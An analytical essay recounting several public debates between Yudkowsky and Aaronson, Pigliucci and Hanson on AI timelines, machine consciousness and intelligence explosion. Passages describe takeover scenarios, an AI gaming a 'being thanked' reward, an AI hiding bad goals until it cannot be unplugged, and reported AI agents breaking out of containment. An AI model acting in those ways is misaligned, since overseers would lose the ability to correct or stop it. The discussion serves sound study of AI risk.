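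His number makes sense on those terms. If "hundreds" to "tens of thousands" means 100 to 100,000 years, with equal weight on each tenfold range, the median is about 3,200 years. But starting the range at 10 years instead of 100 would put a quarter of the probability on 10 to 100 years from now, which is Yudkowsky's whole range, while lowering the median only to 1,000 years. So someone could honestly say "a thousand years" and still have good reason to worry about this century.

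### A feeling expressed in years

Yudkowsky then suggested that "5,000 years" reflected how hard implementing intelligence feels and wasn't an estimate. The figure was his own, as Aaronson had said only "a few thousand". On this view, a person who finds the problem extremely hard and is asked for a date picks a length of time that sounds equally impressive. Aaronson said this was "basically correct".

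Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*. He argued that AI will feel very hard to people who don't know exactly how to do it, so they mistake their ignorance for knowledge that it's far away. He claimed that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, even when they were five years off. Aaronson disputed the history because he thought physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a bomb was feasible if a country turned itself into a uranium-enrichment factory. Michael Vassar, another commenter, replied that as late as 1939 most physicists had believed chain reactions were impossible.

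Aaronson thought the real disagreement was over Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". He saw AI as a problem like cancer or climate change, with a million little keys that open doors onto more little keys.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis seems right, and Aaronson accepted it, but it applies to Yudkowsky as well. If people who lack the design can't tell a hard problem from a distant one, then his own estimate of "one to ten decades" may also be a feeling expressed in years, and he didn't derive it in the conversation. The diagnosis supports a very wide range of dates, as Yudkowsky later told Horgan. In the diavlog he called the question a battle of priors, and said his dispute with Hanson over the speed of an intelligence explosion had ended as one too.

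Aaronson had another objection, which didn't depend on when AI would arrive. In the 2008 comments, Vladimir Nesov urged him to support early work on the problem because nobody could be sure that it was early. Aaronson replied that he understood the argument but wondered how much thinking about the problem so early would help anyone get it right. If AI really has a million little keys, people who prepare before most of them are found may prepare for the wrong kind of AI.

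### Ants, frogs and a basement

Yudkowsky and Aaronson returned to the dispute about keys when they discussed warning signs. Yudkowsky had often written about nine people in a basement whose mathematics suddenly produces a superintelligence. Aaronson said that if AI arrived that way, he had no intuition that it couldn't happen within 20 years. But he presumed it wouldn't arrive that way, because most technological change is a global effort and secret projects by a few people, such as the wartime Manhattan Project, are rare exceptions. He expected to see ant-level AI first, then frog-level AI, and a series of further steps before anything superhuman.

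Yudkowsky said that AI had already passed the level of an ant and was heading for that of a frog. Aaronson asked, "Gosh, how do you judge such things?" Yudkowsky laughed and said he didn't know.

Aaronson's general picture of technology is persuasive, and one of Yudkowsky's readers agreed with it, arguing that mathematics is also a global effort and that an isolated team would probably fail. Job, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, argued that an AI can't deduce everything from inside a room and that experiments take time, which is another reason to expect a slower process.

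But the ant exchange shows a problem with relying on warnings. The two men had no test that could settle whether AI had passed the ant by 2009, and if it had, Aaronson, a computer scientist at MIT, hadn't noticed. One commenter denied that it had, because an ant's abilities lie in its senses and its colony and hardly at all in its own brain. Another, Bram Cohen, guessed that the gap between ant and frog was large and the gap between frog and human fairly small, in which case frog-level AI would give much less warning of human-level AI than its name suggests. Vladimir Levin did name a sign in advance. If within ten years a car could drive him downtown in rush hour and park itself, smoothly and every time, he would conclude that the Singularity might be closer than it looked.

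### Genes and levers

Aaronson said he had recently attended a workshop in the Azores where the participants tried to invent their own theory of Friendly AI. Their first idea was to make the AI feel guilty, which he said would require research into building a Catholic or Jewish AI. Yudkowsky told him he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough.

The second idea was more serious. Genes are very stupid compared with people, yet they influence us enormously, even when we understand how they do it. Even very intelligent people still want food and sex. Perhaps engineers could build an AI that stands in the same relation to us. It might conclude that humans were a waste of its time, but enjoy helping them so much that it couldn't stop.

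Yudkowsky considered genes a prime example of losing control. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people have no explicit drive to maximise their descendants or copy their DNA, only drives that used to lead to descendants. People who use contraception, for example, still desire sex even when it doesn't lead to children. By analogy, an AI built to enjoy being thanked might help people for a while and then find a way to get far more thanks without helping anybody.

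Yudkowsky also thought Aaronson was imagining an AI as a stranger from another tribe, who arrives with desires already in place and has to be persuaded. He answered with a story from an old television show, in which the heroes find an abandoned alien ship that can fly through asteroids, pull out the lever that controls this, and take it home, expecting it to make their own ship do the same. Yudkowsky called this the "detached lever fallacy". He argued that appealing to an AI's sense of duty works only if somebody has built the machinery that makes up that sense.

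That answers the guilt trip, but Aaronson said he was asking how to build the machinery, not assuming it existed. Yudkowsky then asked why, if engineers could add one stable value, they couldn't control the others too. Aaronson replied that humans have many desires that have nothing to do with passing on their genes, and when Yudkowsky told him to name one, he offered higher mathematics. Yudkowsky compared mathematics to ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors ate. People evolved to enjoy some abstract thinking and then invented a purer kind, so the desire for mathematics did grow out of one that their genes produced.

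Aaronson accepted this causal explanation, but it supports his own position more than Yudkowsky seems to have noticed. Evolution selected for one result and produced creatures who love algebra. A designer who selects by results may likewise get values that nobody chose, even though each value has a cause. Yudkowsky's reply works for builders who specify the machinery themselves, which is what he said Friendly AI meant. It doesn't work for builders who train a system until it performs well, which is how companies later made their most capable AI.

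### The complaints about Yudkowsky's manner

The rest of the conversation was about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Aaronson concluded that the theory bothered him less than the "air of satisfaction" that often came with it.

Several commenters on Aaronson's blog had the same reaction to Yudkowsky. The first said he seemed very confident about things nobody had ever seen. Levin called Yudkowsky passionate and pushy about pointless questions, and said he could sympathise with the bullies who had surely beaten Yudkowsky up as a child. Aaronson asked people not to post insults. He wrote that anyone who believed the Singularity was near, and that present actions had a real chance of affecting it, would be sensible to obsess over it.

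Levin apologised but kept to a milder complaint. Yudkowsky had acted as though he was obviously right, and Levin did not see how anyone could take that attitude to such speculative topics. Aaronson admitted that this had sometimes bothered him too. But he objected to the inference that nobody needs to consider what a person says if he sounds like a snotty know-it-all child, which people had often used against him. He added that he and Levin would probably sound just as insufferable explaining evolution to a creationist. Yudkowsky had the same exasperated tone because he regarded his views as equally settled.

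Aaronson was right about the inference. But Levin's second complaint is better than his first because it concerns content, specifically how much confidence the evidence justifies. Levin also pointed out that Yudkowsky was talking to an expert in quantum mechanics who had come with an open mind, not to a creationist.

### Creationists on the same site

People were thinking about creationists because Bloggingheads had just invited some. In August 2009, its Saturday science slot featured a conversation between a historian of science and Paul Nelson, who believes that the Earth is a few thousand years old. After complaints, the staff called the episode a failed experiment. Then the linguist John McWhorter talked with Michael Behe and praised his book. Behe is a biochemist who argues that an intelligent designer must have shaped living things.

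The site removed the Behe video at McWhorter's request. According to Christianity Today, editor-in-chief Robert Wright restored it four days later, and Behe complained that taking it down had already sent the message that nobody could discuss the topic rationally.

Carl Zimmer and the physicist Sean Carroll spoke to Wright by phone and weren't satisfied. On 31 August, Carroll (2009) announced in *Bye to Bloggingheads* that he wouldn't appear on the site again. He wanted viewers to be able to presume that both speakers were worth listening to, since viewers have to rely on the site's judgement on unfamiliar subjects. The next day, Zimmer (2009) gave a stricter standard in *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools*, under which everyone in a forum about science must rely on peer-reviewed work that bears directly on the subject. Wright defended himself in writing and in a recorded discussion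 that lasted an hour and a quarter (Zimmer, 2009, *Robert Wright Speaks…*).

Before either of them left, a commenter on Aaronson's blog asked why the site's Singularity guests drew no similar protest. Horgan, a regular on the site, had more or less called the movement a technology cult, and the commenter found its urgency hard to take seriously given the state of AI. Nobody in the thread answered the question directly.

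Zimmer's standard would probably have kept Yudkowsky off the science episodes. Another commenter searched a large repository of research papers for his work and found none. But if applied strictly, the standard would also exclude Horgan's thesis that the great discoveries are over, and many other interesting conversations about the future.

Carroll's standard gives a better answer. Creationists deny things that biologists have established with a lot of evidence, and no serious biologist agrees with them. The intelligence explosion was a forecast with little evidence for or against it, and Aaronson, who was there as the skeptic, thought it was compatible with everything he knew about physics. That's enough to make it worth discussing, though not enough to make it likely. The commenter still had a point about viewers, since most of them couldn't tell these cases apart by watching.

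### How Aaronson's view changed

Aaronson continued to defend Yudkowsky's right to a hearing without adopting his timeline for AI. In *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago*, published in October 2013, Aaronson told critics of the LessWrong community to debate its ideas, as he had been doing for years, rather than dismiss them because of the sort of people who held them. In an undated reply to a correspondent, he recommended Yudkowsky's writings but still doubted that there was a single key to AI, or that anyone would find one soon.

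By late 2022 Aaronson was lecturing on AI safety himself. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, wrote that none of his own attempts at an overview had come close to Aaronson's. When Aaronson later joined Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for the roundtable *Will AI Destroy Us?*, he was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI.

In September 2026 Aaronson returned to the argument about the basement in a post called *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Twenty years earlier, he wrote, many people like him used to say that a superintelligence wouldn't explode out of some hacker's basement without warning. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites. AI agents had since done such things. He had been right to expect warnings but far off about when they would come. When a commenter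 asked him in 2009 what human intelligence could do that computers were unlikely to do within 20 years, he replied, "Write your comment." Computers could do that several years before the 20 years were up.

Forecasts in 2026 are mostly in decades or less, though they keep changing. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how expected dates came closer and then receded during 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* has since put the probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, nearly double its author's earlier estimate. In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, gave AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These are individual judgements, not a survey of experts, and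 Alexander's target falls well short of the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Aaronson were discussing. Alexander also wrote that nobody knows how fast self-improvement will go, and that it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

Alexander's median is 25 years after the diavlog, near the lower end of Yudkowsky's range. The random-point rule's median date, by contrast, has moved later, from 2062 when applied in 2009 to 2096 when applied in 2026, after 70 years have elapsed, even though AI is now far more capable.

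## Yudkowsky with Massimo Pigliucci, 2010

Massimo Pigliucci doubted that a computer could have a mind at all, whereas Aaronson had disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about when human-level AI would arrive. Pigliucci and Yudkowsky discussed this doubt for much of a 2010 episode of Science Saturday, which Bloggingheads titled "The Great Singularity Debate". Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York with a doctorate in evolutionary biology, had already criticized transhumanism and the Singularity on his blog, Rationally Speaking. When MIRI announced the volunteers' transcript, it said the two men were trying to examine the assumptions that determine whether a singularity is plausible. One of Pigliucci's readers complained that they had barely talked about the singularity itself.

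### Three meanings of "singularity"

According to a viewer, Yudkowsky opened with three definitions of "singularity". These were presumably the three schools he had named in an essay on MIRI's site: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction for newcomers, dates the essay to 2007.

Accelerating Change is Kurzweil's school, which forecasts from smooth curves. Post-Modern Enlightenment (2013), a personal blog that restates the scheme, separates the strong claim that such forecasts are possible from the weaker core claim that technological change feeds on itself. The core claim implies that people who expect about as much change in the future as they have already seen will expect too little. It's easy to believe that change is speeding up without believing that anyone can predict when its results will arrive.

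The Event Horizon is Vinge's idea that nobody can predict what happens after greater-than-human minds arrive. Neumann (2013) used roughly this definition in *The Heuristics of the Hyperhuman*, a guest post on Pigliucci's blog, and a reader asked how Kurzweil could then make any predictions. Others answered that Kurzweil predicts only what happens before the singularity. This doesn't fully answer the question, because he also wrote that our intelligence would eventually saturate the whole universe, which he couldn't know if the future beyond the singularity is unpredictable.

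Yudkowsky defended the Intelligence Explosion, a thesis that doesn't require technological progress to follow a smooth curve or what follows the explosion to be completely unpredictable. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) quotes I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's definition depends on what the machine can do, not on whether it feels anything.

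Pigliucci didn't think the distinctions helped much. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Pigliucci (2011) mocked Kurzweil's charts for lining up arbitrary milestones, such as the Milky Way and rock art, and pointed out that biological evolution has not been accelerating. When readers told him that Yudkowsky's version was different, he replied that he couldn't see how there could be an intelligence explosion without accelerating change. He later added that all three versions seemed "nuts" to him, for slightly different reasons.

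He was right in that an intelligence explosion would be a very fast change. But Accelerating Change is a claim about the whole history of technology, and an intelligence explosion could follow fifty years of stagnation if somebody then found the right design. The faults in Kurzweil's charts therefore don't count against the intelligence explosion. One reader shared Pigliucci's low opinion of Kurzweil and also suspected that the intelligence explosion was wrong, but told Pigliucci he had refuted only "the silliest person in the room". The reader couldn't find the flaw in Yudkowsky's steps, and added that incredulity is not an argument.

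### Sugar

Viewers say Pigliucci turned the conversation from intelligence to consciousness quite early. The two had been discussing whether a machine that simulates intelligence is intelligent. Pigliucci answered with an analogy from biology, which he repeated several times.

Disagreeable Me's *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), a blog post attacking Pigliucci's analogy, quotes an edited passage of the transcript. In it, Pigliucci says that scientists understand photosynthesis very well, both as chemistry and as a logical process, and can simulate the reactions in a computer, but "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar". He argues that the logical structure isn't enough, because the result depends on particular chemicals that behave in particular ways. He thinks minds might be similar, in which case a program with the structure of a brain would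 lack whatever the brain's biology produces.

He later supported this with another example from chemistry. Silicon forms a much narrower range of compounds than carbon does, so silicon-based life may be possible, but that is far from obvious. One viewer was very surprised to hear him suggest in the diavlog that intelligence or consciousness might need carbon atoms.

Pigliucci (2009) had already denied believing in any special life force and said that both intelligence and consciousness result from the activity of a physical brain, so it was unfair of some critics to take this for mysticism. (Lanier, by contrast, had doubted that anyone could explain consciousness by reducing it to parts.) Pigliucci regarded the brain as an organ like the heart, and a simulated heart can't pump real blood. The only conscious systems anyone knows of are biological. There is no accepted theory of which features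 of a brain produce experience, so nobody knows which features a copy could leave out and still be conscious. He argued that people were confidently asserting something they had not shown, not that a conscious computer was impossible.

He also accused his opponents of dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate things, because they treated the mind as software that could leave its hardware. That charge is weaker. Disagreeable Me compares the brain's output to a novel, which can be a paperback or an audiobook. On this view, a novel still needs a physical form but can have more than one.

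### Answers

According to one viewer's summary, Yudkowsky replied that an AI that can solve problems over a sufficiently broad range of areas has intelligence and isn't merely simulating it, because that ability is what we mean by intelligence. Another viewer remembered him comparing thought to arithmetic, saying that people who want sugar want the physical substance, but the right answer to a sum is equally good in any form. Disagreeable Me similarly argues that a simulated calculator is a calculator.

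One commenter objected that this begs the question, because the two men were arguing about whether consciousness is like arithmetic or like photosynthesis. The objection is correct as a point about consciousness, since calling experience a kind of computation doesn't make it one.

One of Pigliucci's readers raised the best-known argument that consciousness doesn't depend on biological neurons, which comes from David Chalmers. Suppose that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If your experience faded, you would be unable to notice, which seems absurd, so presumably it wouldn't fade. Another reader thought that imagining a perfect replacement for a neuron assumes the answer. Pigliucci said that nobody can establish facts about the physical world just by thinking about it.

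But the objection doesn't affect problem-solving. Although simulating photosynthesis produces no sugar, computers can produce chess moves, mathematical proofs, chip layouts or an email that tricks a clerk into transferring money. A proof is a real proof whatever happened inside the machine that found it. The photosynthesis argument could at most show that the machine has no experience.

AI risk doesn't require consciousness, because it concerns what a machine does. A commenter on Neumann's post wrote that a singularity doesn't require a conscious machine, just one smarter than we are. Consciousness doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, but it affects how bad one would be, since a future run by machines that feel nothing may be worth less than one run by machines that enjoy it.

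Consciousness would matter more if high intelligence required it. Pigliucci's evidence for a connection seems to have been that the two occur together in humans and, to a lesser extent, in other higher animals. That is weak evidence, because everything that could do long division was also alive and conscious until the seventeenth century, when people built machines that did arithmetic with gears.

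In his 2009 post, Pigliucci had asked what problem brains are supposed to be solving, if an algorithm is any method of solving a problem in a finite number of steps. If the answer is all of them, from survival to what to have for dinner or which film to see, then the term "algorithm" is so broad that it explains nothing. The same objection could be made to Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as solving problems over a broad range. A discussion of AI risk can avoid the word, though, by listing the abilities that would be dangerous, such as writing software, planning and persuading people.

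It is unclear whether Pigliucci thought a computer could have those abilities. A reader of Disagreeable Me's post couldn't tell from the transcript whether Pigliucci believed a machine could behave just like a human brain, because he seemed to deny it and then to agree. If he agreed, the reader couldn't see what biology had to do with the Singularity, since such a machine could do whatever people can do, including building AI. Disagreeable Me thought Pigliucci was agnostic.

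### Could the material limit what a machine can do?

A version of Pigliucci's argument would apply to a machine's abilities. Disagreeable Me reasons that a brain is a physical object, that physical laws are mathematical and probably computable, and that a computer could therefore simulate a brain, which would behave as the original does. The weakest step is the claim that physical laws are computable, which Disagreeable Me admits may be only approximately true. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that such a simulation is possible in principle, and running one could take enormous resources.

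A reader of Pigliucci's who leaned towards the computational view argued that evolution didn't design the brain in replaceable modules, so it may be impossible to make a recognisable copy of a person that is much smaller or faster than the original brain. The reader added that engineers can't yet build a lasting substitute for a heart, which has a far simpler job. On LessWrong, a commenter imagined organic molecules that perform some calculations vastly faster than silicon can, much as quantum computers beat ordinary ones at certain tasks. He called this argument feeble but not totally ridiculous, and said the brain looked to him like an ordinary neural network that would run on silicon if the silicon were fast enough.

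If something like this were true, it would delay AI that copies brains, but it wouldn't stop engineers from getting the same results by other means, as they did with chess. Pigliucci responded to the chess example by saying that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was better at chess but not more intelligent. Yudkowsky could agree, because he had asked for a broad range of problems and chess is only one. Pigliucci also argued that machines already had far more computing power than the human mind and were still nowhere near intelligent, so power couldn't be what was missing. His premise that machines had more power was doubtful in 2009, since the estimate William Newman had used on Aaronson's blog put hardware equal to the brain about a decade away.

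### Changing goals and pulling plugs

According to the viewer who was surprised about carbon, Pigliucci also suggested that an AI might look at its goals from the outside and spontaneously decide to change them. This was the part of the conversation closest to AI risk, and the viewer thought the suggestion was naive.

A machine can judge its goals only by standards it already has, which was the point of Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi and the pill. People do revise their goals, but often by weighing one desire against another or working out what a vague wish means. A machine with mixed or vague goals might do the same. But there's no reason why its revisions should favour humans, and a harmless AI's goals could drift as easily as a dangerous one's.

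Pigliucci's other remedy, from his 2009 post, was to unplug the machines. He was replying to a scenario in which the superintelligence lives in a simulated world, where the suggestion makes sense if somebody notices the danger in time and the program has no influence outside the simulation. But people build AI to use its answers, and useful answers already give it some influence. A program with bad goals would also have a reason to seem harmless until unplugging it no longer worked.

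### Mind uploading

Mind uploading means copying the pattern of a person's brain into a computer, in the hope that the person will continue there. One of Pigliucci's readers, Ian, recalled that the two men discussed copies of a person in the diavlog. Yudkowsky pointed out that physics treats particles of the same kind as indistinguishable, so in principle two copies of a person could be indistinguishable too. Pigliucci replied, roughly, that personal identity is a macroscopic phenomenon.

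Pigliucci explained his position more fully in the comments on his 2011 post. He thought that remaining the same person requires both psychological continuity and continuity in space and time. He compared an upload, which has your memories, to an identical twin who happens to share your thoughts. One reader said he would happily go mountain climbing if there were a backup of him to activate after a fatal fall. Pigliucci said this was like not minding your death because your twin will survive.

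Ian answered with a series of cases. In one, somebody replaces your atoms one by one while you are awake. In another, somebody kills you, takes your body to Idaho and resuscitates you there. Most people would say you survive both. Combining the two, so that you wake up in Idaho made of new atoms, gives something very like teleportation, with no obvious point at which you stopped existing. The cases are good, but each leaves only one person at the end. If the original survives the copying, there are two people who can disagree and lead separate lives, and Pigliucci's comparison to a twin looks much more apt.

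One can worry about AI without settling any of this. An uploaded engineer can still design chips, perhaps a thousand times faster, even if he isn't really the original engineer. Whether the original survives matters to people who hope to live forever, and Pigliucci suspected that this hope was the real motive. He called singularitarians "a bunch of narcissuses who desperately want to be immortal". Shortly before, the climber had told him that many of them worry more about the future of humanity than about their own deaths.

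### The evidence for an explosion

Ian described part of the diavlog as "burden-of-proof hot potato". Pigliucci's posts show what he would have wanted from Yudkowsky. In 2009, criticizing a talk by Chalmers, he complained that believers in the Singularity extrapolate from the growth of computing power without understanding what causes intelligence, never define the intelligence that is supposed to explode, and then ask everyone else to prove them wrong. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* replied that he had a very poor grasp of Chalmers's argument.

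The complaint about extrapolation is sound, but Yudkowsky didn't rely on hardware trends. The complaint about definitions is more serious. Pigliucci doubted that intelligence is one kind of thing that a simple scale can measure. If it isn't, a machine that becomes "more intelligent" may not get better at improving itself. The Brains Blog describes a discussion of Chalmers's argument in which one speaker raised the possibility that human intelligence is a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Improving one trick would then do little for the rest. The usual feedback argument seems to depend on intelligence being more unified than that. But an explosion could start without general improvement, as long as the machine kept getting better at the tricks that AI research requires.

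Another reader of the 2011 post argued, as Job had on Aaronson's blog, that experiments take time. The reader thought this ruled out the Singularity entirely, because a machine would have to build and test a prototype of each successor. But a program can test changes to its own code without waiting for new hardware to be manufactured.

Pigliucci offered what he called a possible knockdown argument, modelled on Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens. If a singularity is as easy as Kurzweil thinks, and there's nothing special about Earth, one should already have happened somewhere else and the universe should have "awakened". This argument works fairly well against Kurzweil's cosmic forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen after people built a self-improving machine, since we would also see no aliens if technological civilisations were extremely rare.

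People who make a surprising claim bear the burden of proof if they want others to believe it, but a modest chance of disaster can be enough to justify precautions, which is why people buy fire insurance. When a reader asked Pigliucci directly for his own estimates, they were milder than his jokes. He said that AI was possible but far from certain, that it might or might not be able to build better AI, and that there were very likely limits, so the process would eventually stop. Yudkowsky could accept all of that. The danger arises if the limits lie well above human ability, and Pigliucci gave no reason to think that they don't.

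### Viewers' verdicts and Pigliucci's later views

Most of the LessWrong commenters who discussed the diavlog were baffled by Pigliucci. One noted that Pigliucci had written several books and held three doctorates, but found his views so incoherent that watching was painful. Another thought the photosynthesis analogy made sense for consciousness but not for intelligence, and wished Yudkowsky had forced Pigliucci to say which he meant. Instead, the two kept returning to the same points. But a viewer who found Yudkowsky's definition reasonable was glad that the older skeptics' movement and LessWrong were talking, and said Pigliucci had clearly enjoyed himself.

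Opinion on Pigliucci's blog was more divided. Ian told Pigliucci that he had won rhetorically but that it "seemed like you didn't get it at all". Someone else had felt the same way about Yudkowsky. Ian then conceded that Yudkowsky hadn't explained his ideas well either, and proposed a rematch in which the two men would first agree on a rough definition of intelligence and Pigliucci would provisionally grant that minds are computations. That would have been a better debate because they would have had only the Singularity to argue about.

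Pigliucci remained critical. In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, Pigliucci (2013) called the Singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience", while noting that two of his collaborators were fans of LessWrong or closely involved with it. SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* describes his later chapter in the book *Intelligence Unbound* as skeptical that uploading is possible. He also discussed AI in a Singularity.FM interview, *Massimo Pigliucci on Story, Virtue, Character and AI*.

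Other people still use Pigliucci's analogy. *Does consciousness require more than computation* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, includes the same argument that a computer can simulate photosynthesis without producing sugar. Nothing that AI has learned to do since 2010 counts against this argument.

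## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate at Jane Street, 2011

Robin Hanson expected much of the world's thinking to move into machines within about a century, and he thought economic growth would probably speed up a great deal as a result. But he doubted FOOM, the scenario in which one small project gets far ahead of everyone else. Because he didn't share Pigliucci's doubts about machine minds, he and Yudkowsky could skip the questions that had taken up most of the Lanier and Pigliucci diavlogs when they debated in June 2011.

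Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for about ninety minutes at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street. Audio, video and a transcript later became public. The full transcript fills 62 pages of their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also collects their blog posts.

The debate took place on Wednesday 29 June 2011. The book dates the transcript 29 June, and Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky*, which he posted on Sunday 3 July, that they had debated "on Wednesday". LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date as Wednesday 30 June, and Dai and Crowley's page of the same name repeats this, but 30 June 2011 was a Thursday.

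### The motion

Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Neither could remember its exact wording when the moderator asked for it. In Hanson's version, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. In his post afterwards, he wrote "much larger".

The motion is easier to satisfy than it seems. By Hanson's 2008 figures, invading farmers supplied perhaps 20–50% of the later population in the places they reached, and a head start in industry gave Western Europeans less than two and a half times as many descendants as they would otherwise have had. A country whose companies ended up with two-thirds of the world economy would probably make the motion true, even if it took them thirty years. But the speakers argued almost entirely about what Yudkowsky called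 "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose AI reprograms itself and overtakes the world in weeks. A listener could consistently find that far-fetched and still vote for the motion. In the LessWrong thread *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011*, one commenter thought the motion was obviously true because Google and Facebook already controlled more of the world than early farmers or industrialists had.

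### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky began by arguing that it had taken little to make a human brain. Evolution is a simple and extremely slow design process. If two parents have sixteen children and only two of them reproduce, selection has kept one in eight, which is three bits of information in a generation. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which he considered at least 90% to be junk, and some 30,000 genes have to build the whole body. He concluded that the brain was less complicated than Windows Vista, though much better designed, and guessed that researchers were about ten deep insights short of understanding intelligence.

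Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden jump was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two separated about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have redesigned much, and they have nearly all the same brain areas. Yet chimps contribute almost nothing to the economy and don't beat us at any science. Yudkowsky said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. If intelligence works like that, an AI project could look unimpressive until shortly before it became overwhelming.

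The machine would also start with advantages that no brain has. It could inspect its own code, run experiments on which of its mental processes worked better, and buy or steal more computers. Six billion people, he said, are not six billion times as smart as one person, because they can only combine their efforts by talking. And a machine that thought a million times faster than a human would live through all the time since Socrates in eight hours. (The right figure is about 21 hours, which makes no difference to the argument.)

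A man in the audience objected that thinking isn't the bottleneck, because an AI would have to deal with stock exchanges that run at human speed, and a factory that can build tanks takes a long time to build. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine two aliens watching the first humans. One isn't worried, because human brains have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, so humans can't grow new limbs or spit venom however clever they are. Humans built factories instead, and an AI might likewise build its own infrastructure. In Yudkowsky's example, it works out how proteins fold and then emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that ships the proteins within 72 hours.

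That's a good answer to whether an AI could get around human industry, but a weaker answer to how fast it could do so. It assumes that the proteins work more or less the first time, because every failed attempt adds another three days, however fast the machine thinks. When Yudkowsky used the same example in 2008, Hanson replied that it assumed an extreme degree of intelligence. An AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined.

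### Hanson's case

Hanson began by conceding that somebody should be working on the problem and that Yudkowsky might be right, though he thought the chance was small. The basement story reminded him of Captain Nemo and of Bond villains, who invent whole technologies on an island with a few helpers. Real innovation, he said, comes from many small improvements by many people, most of whom depend on each other.

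Hanson took his evidence from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the three events that had sharply raised the growth rate of the human world. The first humans displaced their rivals completely. Farmers displaced theirs only partly, because their neighbours copied them and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it didn't take over the world. Hanson explained that copying, trading and sharing had become easier each time, so late starters gained too. If that trend continues, the next transition should be less lopsided than the last.

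Three cases are limited evidence for a trend, and Hanson later called the resulting prior "weak". But the argument also proposes a mechanism, and one can ask whether that mechanism applies to AI.

Hanson also argued that a mind's power depends less on its "architecture", or overall design, than on its "content", meaning everything it knows and knows how to do. He compared minds to cities. If somebody built a new city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes than New York's, hardly anyone would move there, because what makes New York good is the enormous number of people doing particular things in it. Similarly, he thought an AI that started with a brilliant design but no content would have to catch up with a whole civilisation.

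Hanson pointed to Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules, including its rules for rewriting rules. It improved for a while and then ran out of useful changes. Lenat decided that it had known too little, and spent the following years on Cyc, a huge store of hand-entered knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that after fifteen years Cyc didn't even work as well as Eurisko had, which was slight evidence against the theory that Eurisko had lacked content. Hanson said Cyc might not have enough content yet. Yudkowsky got the better of this exchange, since Hanson could have given that answer however much content Cyc had. But Cyc's failure may show only that typing in facts was the wrong way to acquire content, a possibility Hanson's post allowed for.

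### The best exchanges

For about the first half hour, the speakers kept answering different questions. Yudkowsky noticed this and separated two of them, asking how much better than a human brain a mind could be and whether one group would reach that level alone. An audience member then asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the present world. Hanson had no doubt that it could. When Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked about an object that size, Hanson said it probably could too.

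After that, Hanson clearly wasn't claiming that the human brain was anywhere near the limit. He told another questioner that the debate was about how local change would be at the start, not how fast it might eventually become.

A woman asked Hanson whether a long series of improvements, each making the next one easier, wouldn't soon look like one or two big ones. Hanson answered that it depended on how many people were contributing, since a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few. Yudkowsky said, to laughter, that he had a slight suspicion Jane Street used its own language. Someone replied that it was "not proprietary" but "esoteric". Yudkowsky's objection was fair, because a successful firm had evidently decided that a specialised tool was worth having fewer people to improve it.

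Hanson and Yudkowsky argued longest about secrecy. Hanson said that companies that settle in Silicon Valley accept that their ideas will leak, because they pick up other companies' ideas in return. Yudkowsky couldn't think of an industry where rivals deliberately traded discoveries among themselves and shut out everyone else. He said that firms either published their discoveries or kept them secret, and that AI projects mostly rewrote their own code from scratch. Asked whether the team in the basement would release anything before it was ready to take over the world, he said, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." His institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that others would publish theirs.

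Hanson denied that a better brain design explained the gap between humans and chimps. He thought humans had crossed a cultural threshold by using language to accumulate what earlier generations had learned, and that chimps couldn't do the same. He also thought that chimps' main handicap in human society was that they won't take orders. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimps would make good scientists. Hanson didn't answer the question, but said that plenty of laboratory jobs didn't need much intelligence.

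The culture explanation is plausible, but it supports Hanson's position less than he seems to have thought. If humans came to dominate because chimps couldn't copy them, then the outcome with AI depends on who can copy the leader. Rival teams with similar machines probably can, but people can't because, as Yudkowsky put it, a brain isn't "end-user modifiable". Hanson's account therefore makes it less likely that one AI overtakes all the others, but the AIs together are still quite likely to overtake us.

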